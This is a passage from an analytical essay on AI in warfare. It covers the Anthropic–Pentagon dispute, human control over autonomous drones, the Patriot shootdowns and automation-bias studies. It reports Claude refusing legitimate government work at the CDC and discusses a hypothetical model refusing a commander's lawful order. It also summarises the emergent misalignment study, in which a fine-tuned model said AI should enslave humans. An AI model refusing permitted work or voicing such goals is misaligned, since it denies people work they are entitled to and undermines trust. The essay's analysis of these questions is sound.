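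The two rulings are compatible because the statutes differ, but the judges also described Claude differently. Lin treated the restrictions as part of the contract, while the majority treated them as part of the model. Fortune (2026) had reported in February that they were in both. The courts differed partly because they treated different things as the product. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its ability, in theory, to supply updates. A copy the department has already installed can't change, but the next version could refuse more. Hegseth asked for new models within 30 days of release, which made his department more dependent on what developers do next and left less time to test each version.

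The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals. The refusals described in Lin's order occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. They are evidence that a developer's training can accidentally obstruct a legitimate government task, but weak evidence that Claude would fail in battle, because the military used a different version.

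The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Neither court decided whether a developer or a government should settle the question of autonomous weapons.

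The state did not act as a single party in this dispute either. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, another Anthropic model. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. But in July OpenAI published principles that rule out using its technology under Pentagon contracts for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*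 (2026). As written, these exclusions are at least as broad as the two that Anthropic lost its contracts over.

The exclusions could be consistent with the department's demand for all lawful uses if they only repeat what the law and the department's own policies already require, or if the department decides when they apply. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in the OpenAI deal as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor. Under OpenAI's principles, companies "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", which is a smaller role than Anthropic claimed.

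More than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on the military use of Gemini, Google's model, and a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Meanwhile, the department found replacements for Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was close to moving all classified AI work off those models and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

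The scope of an exclusion like OpenAI's is unclear because it depends on what counts as part of the weapon. Suppose a language model at headquarters reads the intelligence reports, divides the 10 square kilometres into sectors and sends the 20 drones into them. The drones then use their own software to choose radars. The language model only helped with planning if the weapon is just the drone. But if the weapon includes the software that assigns drones to targets, as CSIS argued in *Defining Autonomy*, the language model is part of an autonomous weapon.

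Sources even disagree about what Anthropic's terms prohibit. Michael complained that the terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the uses that the company permitted. Reading the contract could settle that disagreement, but it would still leave open what counts as part of a weapon.

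### Who should decide on lawful uses?

The case for the government rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, and Congress can outlaw the weapon, but neither can vote out a company's chief executive. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to plan around many different policies set by people nobody elected. Michael welcomed the September ruling because no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

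One difficulty is that "lawful" leaves a lot open. The department makes the first judgement about whether its own plans are legal, and outsiders may never hear of a classified one. The law may also not cover a new technology, as Amodei argued about surveillance. Another difficulty is that the government's right to decide how it fights doesn't oblige any particular company to help. Lin similarly wrote that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

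The case for the developer rests on its knowledge of its own product. A manufacturer that knows its parachutes sometimes fail to open may refuse to sell them, even to a government and though parachuting is legal. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

But the department and outside firms test each new Claude model before approving it, and the department knows far more than Anthropic about the battlefield. It may also reasonably judge that using an unreliable weapon is better than losing a battle. This part of the dispute depends on what each side knows, so shared test results could narrow it. If a later model proved reliable enough, the objection would no longer apply.

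The surveillance exclusion is different because the objection is to the aims the model would serve, and a better model would make the problem worse. The weapons exclusion also rests partly on values. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic has expert knowledge of how its models fail, but it has no special authority on what a democracy should permit, only the ordinary freedom to turn down work.

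The two arguments are therefore compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere, because it can then decide what its forces do while the company decides what it sells. They conflict when the government depends on one supplier or punishes a supplier for refusing. Anthropic's lawsuit concerns the second situation.

### When a model refuses a lawful order

Suppose the commander orders the language model at headquarters to send the drones against the isolated radar, which is a lawful target. The model refuses because its developer trained it to stay out of autonomous attacks. On Christiano's definition, it is misaligned with the commander because it isn't trying to do what the commander wants, but it is aligned with its developer, whose specification it follows exactly. The government's position depends on what it knew when it bought the model. If the restriction was written into the contract,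 the government got the model it agreed to buy.

Armies punish soldiers who refuse lawful orders, but they also expect soldiers to refuse unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A model that can refuse to attack a surrendering crew has to distinguish forbidden orders from permitted ones, and it will sometimes get this wrong. An army that wants any protection against unlawful orders therefore has to accept some mistaken refusals of lawful ones. The remaining dispute is over who decides which orders the model should refuse, and whether that boundary should follow the law exactly or leave a margin.

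The timing of the refusal matters a great deal to the commander. If the commander knows of the restriction a month ahead, other software can do the job, and the restriction is much like a truck's load limit. If the commander discovers it while aircraft are on their way to the radars, pilots may die. Full disclosure and testing would remove most of the danger of discovering it late, even if the government and the developer never agreed on values.

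In a sworn declaration, Michael described an arrangement that would be harder to accept. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to either restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. But if Michael's account is right, a commander who needed an exception during an attack would have had to wait for the company to respond.

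### Could training for war damage the rest of the model?

Some AI researchers worry that training a model for one harmful task can change how it behaves on other tasks. A model that learns to choose people to kill without objecting might become less careful about harm in general, including with ordinary users. This risk would give a developer a reason to refuse to train such a model for a government, even one it trusted completely.

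The best-known evidence comes from a model trained on computer code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent purpose of the task as well as from the task itself.

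This supports the worry only indirectly, because training that presents an attack as lawful and authorised may be closer to the security class than to the secret sabotage. The argument also applies only if the military wants a retrained model. If Lin is right that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, the company could have dropped them without changing Claude. According to Anthropic, government customers gave Claude only positive feedback outside the contract talks, but that feedback reflects how well Claude did their work and doesn't show how it behaved elsewhere. The models the department is now having tuned for military use would make a better test. Their developers could ask each model the same unrelated questions before and after tuning and publish both sets of answers.

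## Control as the power to steer: why a human in the loop may control little

A weapon can be aligned with its commander, in that it does exactly what the commander wants, even when the commander cannot steer it. Suppose the radio link to the 20 drones in the earlier example fails in the fifth minute, and the drones then destroy every enemy radar and spare the clinic. The commander will be pleased, but could not have stopped the drones in the remaining 25 minutes if they had dived at the clinic instead.

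Control is a capacity, so people can have it without using it, as a driver on an empty road controls the brakes without touching them. Whether somebody controls a weapon depends on what would have happened if that person had wanted something different, which a successful mission doesn't show. It also matters who is supposed to have control, over what, when and by what means. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) organises its account of human control around these questions. An operator may control a single dive, for instance, while the commander controls the area in which dives can happen.

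### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop if the weapon attacks only on that person's command. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can override it. Humans are out of the loop if nobody has any input after the weapon is activated.

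In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop using these terms. He points out that whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how the loop is defined. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the loop covers all of driving, the driver is in it, because she steers and can switch the system off. If it covers only speed and distance, she is on it.

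Whether the commander of the 20 drones is in the loop also depends on how the loop is described. If it includes the decision to release them, the commander is in it. But Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for what the human contributes. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. This person is in the loop by any definition, but knows nothing about the target and has no basis for refusing. The US government similarly said at the Geneva arms talks that an operator who reflexively approves the weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh,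 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

The only real power the person in the room has is to stop pressing the button. That would prevent every attack, lawful or not, because the bulb looks the same each time.

### Controllable and observable

Engineers call a system controllable if someone can bring it from any state to any desired state by choosing the right inputs. A car with an accelerator and brakes but no steering wheel isn't fully controllable, because the driver can choose how far along the road it goes but not which side it is on.

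A system is observable if someone can work out its state from what they can measure. A driver with a speedometer and no windows can calculate how far the car has travelled, but not where it is unless they know where it started.

An operator with only a stop button can stop the weapon but can't see what it is about to hit. An operator whose drone sends video but accepts no commands could watch it dive at a clinic and be unable to prevent it. Operators need to be able to put a drone into the states that matter, such as "attack broken off", and to know when to do so, but they don't need to be able to put it into every possible state.

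In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a further limit, the law of requisite variety. A controller needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different responses. The simplest version assumes that if the controller responds the same way to different situations, the outcomes will differ. A controller with R responses who faces D situations then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With four situations and two responses, at least two outcomes remain possible, even if the controller wants only one.

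Suppose an operator can only approve or veto each of a drone's attacks. That is enough to let the drone destroy an isolated military radar and to stop it from attacking a weather radar. But if a military radar's crew is trying to surrender, the operator can't make the drone wait until they are clear and then destroy the radar.

The operator's side can solve this problem by adding a "wait" button, which gives the operator another response. It can also reduce the number of situations that can arise, for example by sending the drones only where there are no clinics and no crews near the radars. Limiting the situations in advance is how people can have some control over a weapon they can't reach after launch.

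### What survives the lost link

Boulanin and colleagues divide control measures into limits on the weapon, limits on its environment, and interaction between the weapon and its users. The table sorts these measures by when people apply them and shows how losing the link affects them.

| Measure | When people apply it | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and target type | Before launch | Still work if navigation, clock and target recognition work, but nobody can change them |
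| Keeping civilians and friendly forces out of the area | Before launch, sometimes during flight | Still works, and the commander may be able to warn more people by other means |
| Approval of each attack | During flight | Lost, so the drones can't attack |
| Veto or abort | During flight | Lost, so the drones can attack without anyone stopping them |
| Instruction to return or shut down if the link fails | During design or mission planning | Takes effect because the link has failed |

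The commander's limits of 10 square kilometres, 30 minutes and air-defence radars therefore still apply. They should prevent the drones from flying to the next town or attacking a bus. They don't help if a ceasefire begins during the flight, or with the weather radar.

When the link to the operator is lost, a drone that needs approval can't attack, but the operator can no longer stop a drone that attacks unless someone objects. An enemy with a jammer can therefore disarm a drone that needs approval, which gives the enemy some control over it. This gives militaries a strong reason to build drones that carry on without a link, as both sides in Ukraine have done for the last stretch of an attack.

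Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's override, from control by design, which relies on testing and on building the weapon to behave predictably. The 2012 US directive required both. Under one of its rules, a weapon that can't complete an attack as its operators intended must either end the attack or ask for further input. If the weapon has lost its link to the operators, it can only end the attack.

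Control by design belongs mainly to the people who chose the design, perhaps years earlier. Instructing drones to return home when the link fails limits what they can do, but it doesn't let anyone respond to what the drones find.

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues wrote that armed forces operated all existing autonomous weapons under some form of direct human supervision. That is no longer true. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, so nobody could have called them back.

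### Two seconds per target

Suppose instead that the link holds and one operator must approve every attack. If each drone proposes a target every 40 seconds, the 20 drones send 30 requests a minute, which leaves the operator two seconds for each. Over the whole mission, the operator would have to answer 900 requests. Looking away for 20 seconds would leave ten requests waiting.

If N drones each send a request every T seconds, one operator has T/N seconds per request. If 20 drones each send a request every 40 seconds and checking a target properly takes 20 seconds, one operator can serve two drones, and the group needs ten operators working without a pause. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for robot crews, quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and a safety officer. For 20 drones with one payload each, that makes 41 people, which would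 remove much of the reason for using a swarm.

Two seconds may be enough to reject a target that is plainly outside the area, but not to find out whether the building beside a radar is a clinic and whether anyone is inside. But Horowitz and Scharre still regard a fighter pilot as being in control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to fire at an aircraft that appears only on sensors. The pilot already knows the mission, the weapon and the likely enemy, so can do most of the thinking beforehand. The drone operator faces a new place and new bystanders with each request.

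An operator with two seconds to decide has as much formal authority as one with an hour. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as military AI speeds up operations, operators keep the authority to decide but have less time to use it, and the software determines which information they see first. Their essay offers no measurements, so judging how worried to be requires evidence of what people do when a machine advises them and they have very little time.

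### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented cases in combat are more than 20 years old and involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, writes that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an attack.

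During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile because its descent met the computer's very broad criteria. The aircraft also failed to answer an electronic identification request, probably because of a power fault that its crew didn't know about.

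The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed their rules of engagement. They could have held their fire, but they had too little information to use that control well, because the communications equipment that would have shown them the wider picture of the airspace was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

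Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that an officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

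This failure was different from the first. The officer's order did affect the weapon, but he either didn't know or had forgotten what it would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence for aborting looked clear only in hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. If the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew that trusted the computer because it rarely mistook aircraft for missiles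 would have trusted its alarms too much.

The board called for more operator control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already recommended operating the Patriot manually. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight and was teaching crews to question the computer, but in tests crews made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that more training can fully solve the problem, because people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to intervene.

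### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and whether the advice was right.

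Among those who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include people who switched to the right answer, so they measure influence rather than error. Participants switched most often when the adviser was a well-trained human analyst.

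Critics could fairly object that soldiers aren't ordinary members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

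Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would suggest widespread algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and there was no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 trials. They analysed 516, so they seem to have left out almost none.

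The result for automation bias is more encouraging. It suggests that military education may help, although the experiment can't separate the effect of education from that of selecting people who apply to West Point. The cadets were judging pictures of aircraft, with nobody's life at stake, and they answered ten questions, not 900. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. These are the main errors that an operator on the loop has to avoid.

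More accurate automation may not make people better at supervising it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Letting a human make the final decision doesn't guarantee a better one either. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

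### Approval times in Gaza

The most disputed wartime evidence concerns Lavender, software the Israeli military used to search databases of suspected fighters in Gaza and recommend targets. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to decide on each target. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who cite a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They believe Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

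The argument about timing depends on missing information, and records of how long analysts spent on each target would settle it, but not the question of who had control. If commanders accept a low level of confidence, an analyst who studies every file for an hour still has to apply that threshold. Much of the control then lies with the people who set the threshold, and records of the analysts' time won't show whether they set it responsibly.

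American forces have also reduced the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If the number of targets stays the same, each person has to handle a hundred times as many, and the software has to do most of the checking. These figures don't show that the 20 people approved targets carelessly.

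### Nobody can recall a shell

This standard may be too high. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort an attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that a thrown rock cannot be called back, and that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the catapult. They say the demand would rule out many weapons that armies have long used without controversy, including fire-and-forget missiles.

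They are right that a person can control a weapon without being able to call it back. A gunner who understands the gun, knows what is at the target and chooses when to fire has a good deal of control, all of it before firing. But the comparison overlooks that the user of an autonomous weapon leaves open at least one thing the gunner decides. Boulanin and colleagues note that the user of an ordinary weapon picks the specific target, time and place, even if the weapon may miss.

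A shell usually lands within a minute or two, near where the gunner aimed it. A drone that searches for half an hour may meet an ambulance that was in another town when the commander released it. In Ashby's terms, if the drone's link is down, neither the gunner nor the commander has any response available after launch, but the drone can encounter many more situations that call for one.

Landmines are a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than shells are, because they too wait for something to set them off. Armies tried to control them with fences and warning signs, but Boulanin and colleagues observe that these measures failed to protect civilians. In 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The long use of weapons that nobody can recall therefore doesn't show that the law will always tolerate them. Horowitz and Scharre themselves add that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon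 could attack many wrong targets, which a single faulty shell can't do.

The comparison does suggest a sensible way to limit drones without a link: make them more like shells by restricting them to a smaller area for less time. If unexpected people and vehicles turn up at a steady rate across an area, the number the drones meet is roughly proportional to the area multiplied by the time. The commander in the example allowed 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes. Allowing one square kilometre for five minutes would cut the expected number of these encounters by a factor of 60. But the commander would then have to know fairly precisely where the radars were, and an army that knows this has less need of drones that search.

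## Meaningful human control: whose reasons must the weapon follow?

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for human control that is good enough to support lawful and responsible decisions. Having a human in the loop is not sufficient, because a person who presses a button whenever a light goes on controls almost nothing. Diplomats, campaigners and officers have all used the term, partly because it leaves open how much control is enough and whose decisions the weapon should carry out.

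### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, his ministry had written that letting a drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and legal if the software applied the law of war properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, replied that a human always sets some limits on a weapon's mission and that this is not enough. A promise of human control therefore rules out little unless someone specifies the kind of control.

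The group called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and set three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, and the weapon's likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

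Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) applied the idea to a weapon that armies already had. A sensor-fused shell searches a preset area for a signal such as the heat of a tank's engine and strikes the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. The commander controls it through the target description, the size and position of the area, and the length of the search. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can know what else the shell might hit.

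This standard becomes unclear when applied to the 20 drones. Their commander took a positive action by releasing them, but can't know why a particular drone selected a particular antenna. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several targets, but not that a weapon may carry out several attacks if each needs a fresh assessment of the target and its surroundings. The three requirements don't settle whether the commander launched one attack on an air-defence network or a separate attack on each radar, so the judgement again depends on how the action is described.

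As the phrase spread, its meaning became looser. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were leaving out "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so by definition no such weapon could be under that control. Wood (2026), who defends some uses of weapons that run without human oversight, calls certain readings of the phrase "bans in disguise".

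Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs defining. Article 36 (2016) said it had always offered the phrase to structure a debate, not to conclude it. The UN's expert group now prefers other wording.

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, criticizes all three original requirements. She argues that the law of war already requires the information, that making a human start each attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability comes after the attack, so it can't affect what the weapon does. Her last point is the weakest. Roff replies, in effect, that people who expect to answer for an outcome behave differently beforehand.

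### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the fullest philosophical account of the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin with the general question of when a person is morally responsible for an action. They take their answer from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who say that the person must have "guidance control" over it.

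Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads a person to act must respond to reasons. Through it, the person must be able to recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help and know he ought to go out, but still be unable to. Second, the process must be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are someone else's. People make a process their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly blame or praise them for the results. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has made that method their own and can't blame the coin afterwards.

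As compatibilists, Fischer and Ravizza think people can be responsible even if earlier causes fully explain what they do. This makes their theory easier to extend to machines, because if responsibility required a special human power to escape causation, it might disappear whenever a machine took over part of a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which people act, and turn each of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions into a requirement for the weapon and the people around it.

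### Tracking

The first requirement is tracking. A weapon must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the truth. Let C stand for "there is a clinic beside the radar". A drone tracks C if both of these hold:

- If C were true, the drone would register C.
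- If C were false, the drone would not register C.

The drone must also track reasons, meaning it would behave differently if the relevant people had different moral reasons. Because no sensor is perfect, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require this tracking only to meet a threshold of reliability, which they don't specify.

A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates the problem. It did well, but someone noticed that it was relying on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would probably have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A drone that finds air defences by their radar emissions may likewise get right answers by tracking the wrong thing.

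Suppose the 20 drones carry a map of protected buildings but can't recognise people, and that their commander wants to obey the law.

| Situation | What the drones do | Do they track it? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic beside the radar is on their map | Break off | Yes |
| Medics opened an aid post beside another radar this morning | Dive | No, the map is out of date |
| An antenna belongs to a weather radar | Dive | No, they follow the signal and not its military use |
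| A crew raises its hands | Dive | No, they can't detect surrender |
| The commander agrees to a ceasefire after the link fails | Continue | No, the commander's reasons have changed but the drones can't respond |

Better software would fix some of these failures, and so would a better choice of where to use the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it has its own lane. Limits on where and how long the drones can fly serve the same purpose.

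### Tracing

The second requirement, tracing, applies to systems that many people design and use. At least one of them must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The requirement extends the reasoning we apply to drunk drivers. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still hold them responsible because the crash traces back to a sober decision to drink before driving.

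It matters that the same person meets both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders do, but they overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Tracing fails even though everyone is honest and somebody knows each relevant fact. They call this a responsibility gap, a problem that has its own literature.

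Neither requirement depends on having a person in the loop. Suppose a commander who has tested the drones thoroughly, and expects to answer for them, releases them for five minutes over an uninhabited desert where every radar is military and unmanned. Both requirements could be met even though nobody can intervene. Now suppose the link holds over the village and an operator approves every attack, with two seconds to decide on each. If the operator assumes the software has ruled out weather radars, and the developer assumes the operator will, the drones hit the weather radar with the operator's approval. The system has failed to track whether the radar was in military use, and if nobody else understands the whole arrangement, tracing fails too.

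Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think critics are right that the robots of their day couldn't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires, and that a robot attacking unsupervised in an unpredictable environment would not be under meaningful human control. Their account therefore doesn't give armies general permission to use autonomous weapons.

### The criminal commander

Suppose a different commander wants the radar crews dead whether or not they surrender, and chooses these drones because they can't recognise raised hands. The drones do exactly what this commander wants. The commander understands them perfectly and knows that others would condemn the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses an undiscriminating weapon for an unlawful attack. They conclude that this case meets both requirements, and say that control is necessary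 but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

This fits the ordinary meaning of control, since a murderer controls the knife. But it also means, oddly, that the same drones are out of control under a commander who wants to spare prisoners, and that this commander could bring them under control by ceasing to care about prisoners. The commanders with the fewest scruples would therefore find it easiest to comply with a treaty that required only that weapons track their commander's reasons.

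One solution is to keep the broad meaning of control and rely on a separate rule to forbid the attack, which IHL already has. The other is to count only reasons that the law accepts. The drones would then fail to track surrender no matter who launched them. This also creates a problem, because the criminal commander's attack would no longer be under meaningful human control, even though the commander planned it and it went as planned. A court would then need a different term for the control the commander plainly had.

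### Which reasons are relevant?

Under the tracking requirement, the reasons a weapon responds to need only be human. They could belong to operators, designers, programmers, legislators or policymakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave the choice open. They write that whether a system is under meaningful human control depends on which reasons count, whose they are, and how well the system must respond to them. People who disagree on these points can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular weapon is under meaningful human control.

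Their example of the driverless car suggests whose reasons should take priority. The car should obey the traffic rules that public authorities set, and perhaps some unwritten conventions, but not a driver's peculiar interpretation of them. By analogy, a weapon should follow the law of war before it follows its commander. Where the law allows several options, such as which of two isolated radars to destroy first, the commander's reasons are the obvious ones to follow.

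Observers disagree about whether a language model is under control when it refuses a lawful order because of its developer's training, just as they disagreed about whether it was aligned. The definition allows the relevant humans to be designers, so the developer could say the model is under control while the commander says it is not.

The radar crew are not among the people whose reasons the weapon must track, because they neither designed nor deployed it. Their raised hands are a fact in the environment that, under the law, gives the commander a reason to stop. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, so observers could still disagree about how reliably the drones must respond to raised hands.

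Wood challenges the tracking requirement itself. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C). A colleague who will fall ill if the room is too cold is about to visit, so Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat cannot detect that reason, but Wood argues that it is still under his control. To answer the objection that a thermostat is too simple to compare with an autonomous system, he imagines a thermostat that learns how warm he feels and cools the room when he wears a thick sweater. The colleague suffers, but Wood says that he himself is at fault for not thinking ahead.

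Defenders of tracking can reply that they never meant control in this everyday sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly distinguish causing an effect from the kind of rational control that supports moral responsibility. But Wood's example also challenges that distinction, because he is responsible for the cold room even though the thermostat did not respond to the relevant reason. If the drones destroy the weather radar, Wood can say that the commander controlled them and was careless, whereas on the tracking account, control failed. The first description suggests choosing better limits before launch, and the second suggests building a drone that can tell the radars apart.

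For Wood, the reasons that count are roughly those of the person who deploys the weapon. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out their users' decisions, from "will-offloading" systems, to which users hand over decisions. Limits on targets, area and time can keep a weapon will-extending even when nobody can communicate with it. He assumes that states and developers act in good faith, and thinks rules would be pointless otherwise. This assumption leaves out criminal commanders, whom such rules are partly meant to restrain.

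### Different weapons, different standards

A rival approach, the differentiated model, varies the required amount of human control with the weapon, its task and its surroundings, instead of setting one standard for every weapon. Humans must have enough control to fill three roles. As a fail-safe, a human prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", a human keeps enough control that a court can hold someone criminally responsible. As a moral agent, a human makes the decisions about life and death, so that no one dies because of a machine's decision alone. This last role exists partly for the sake of the people targeted, including enemy soldiers.

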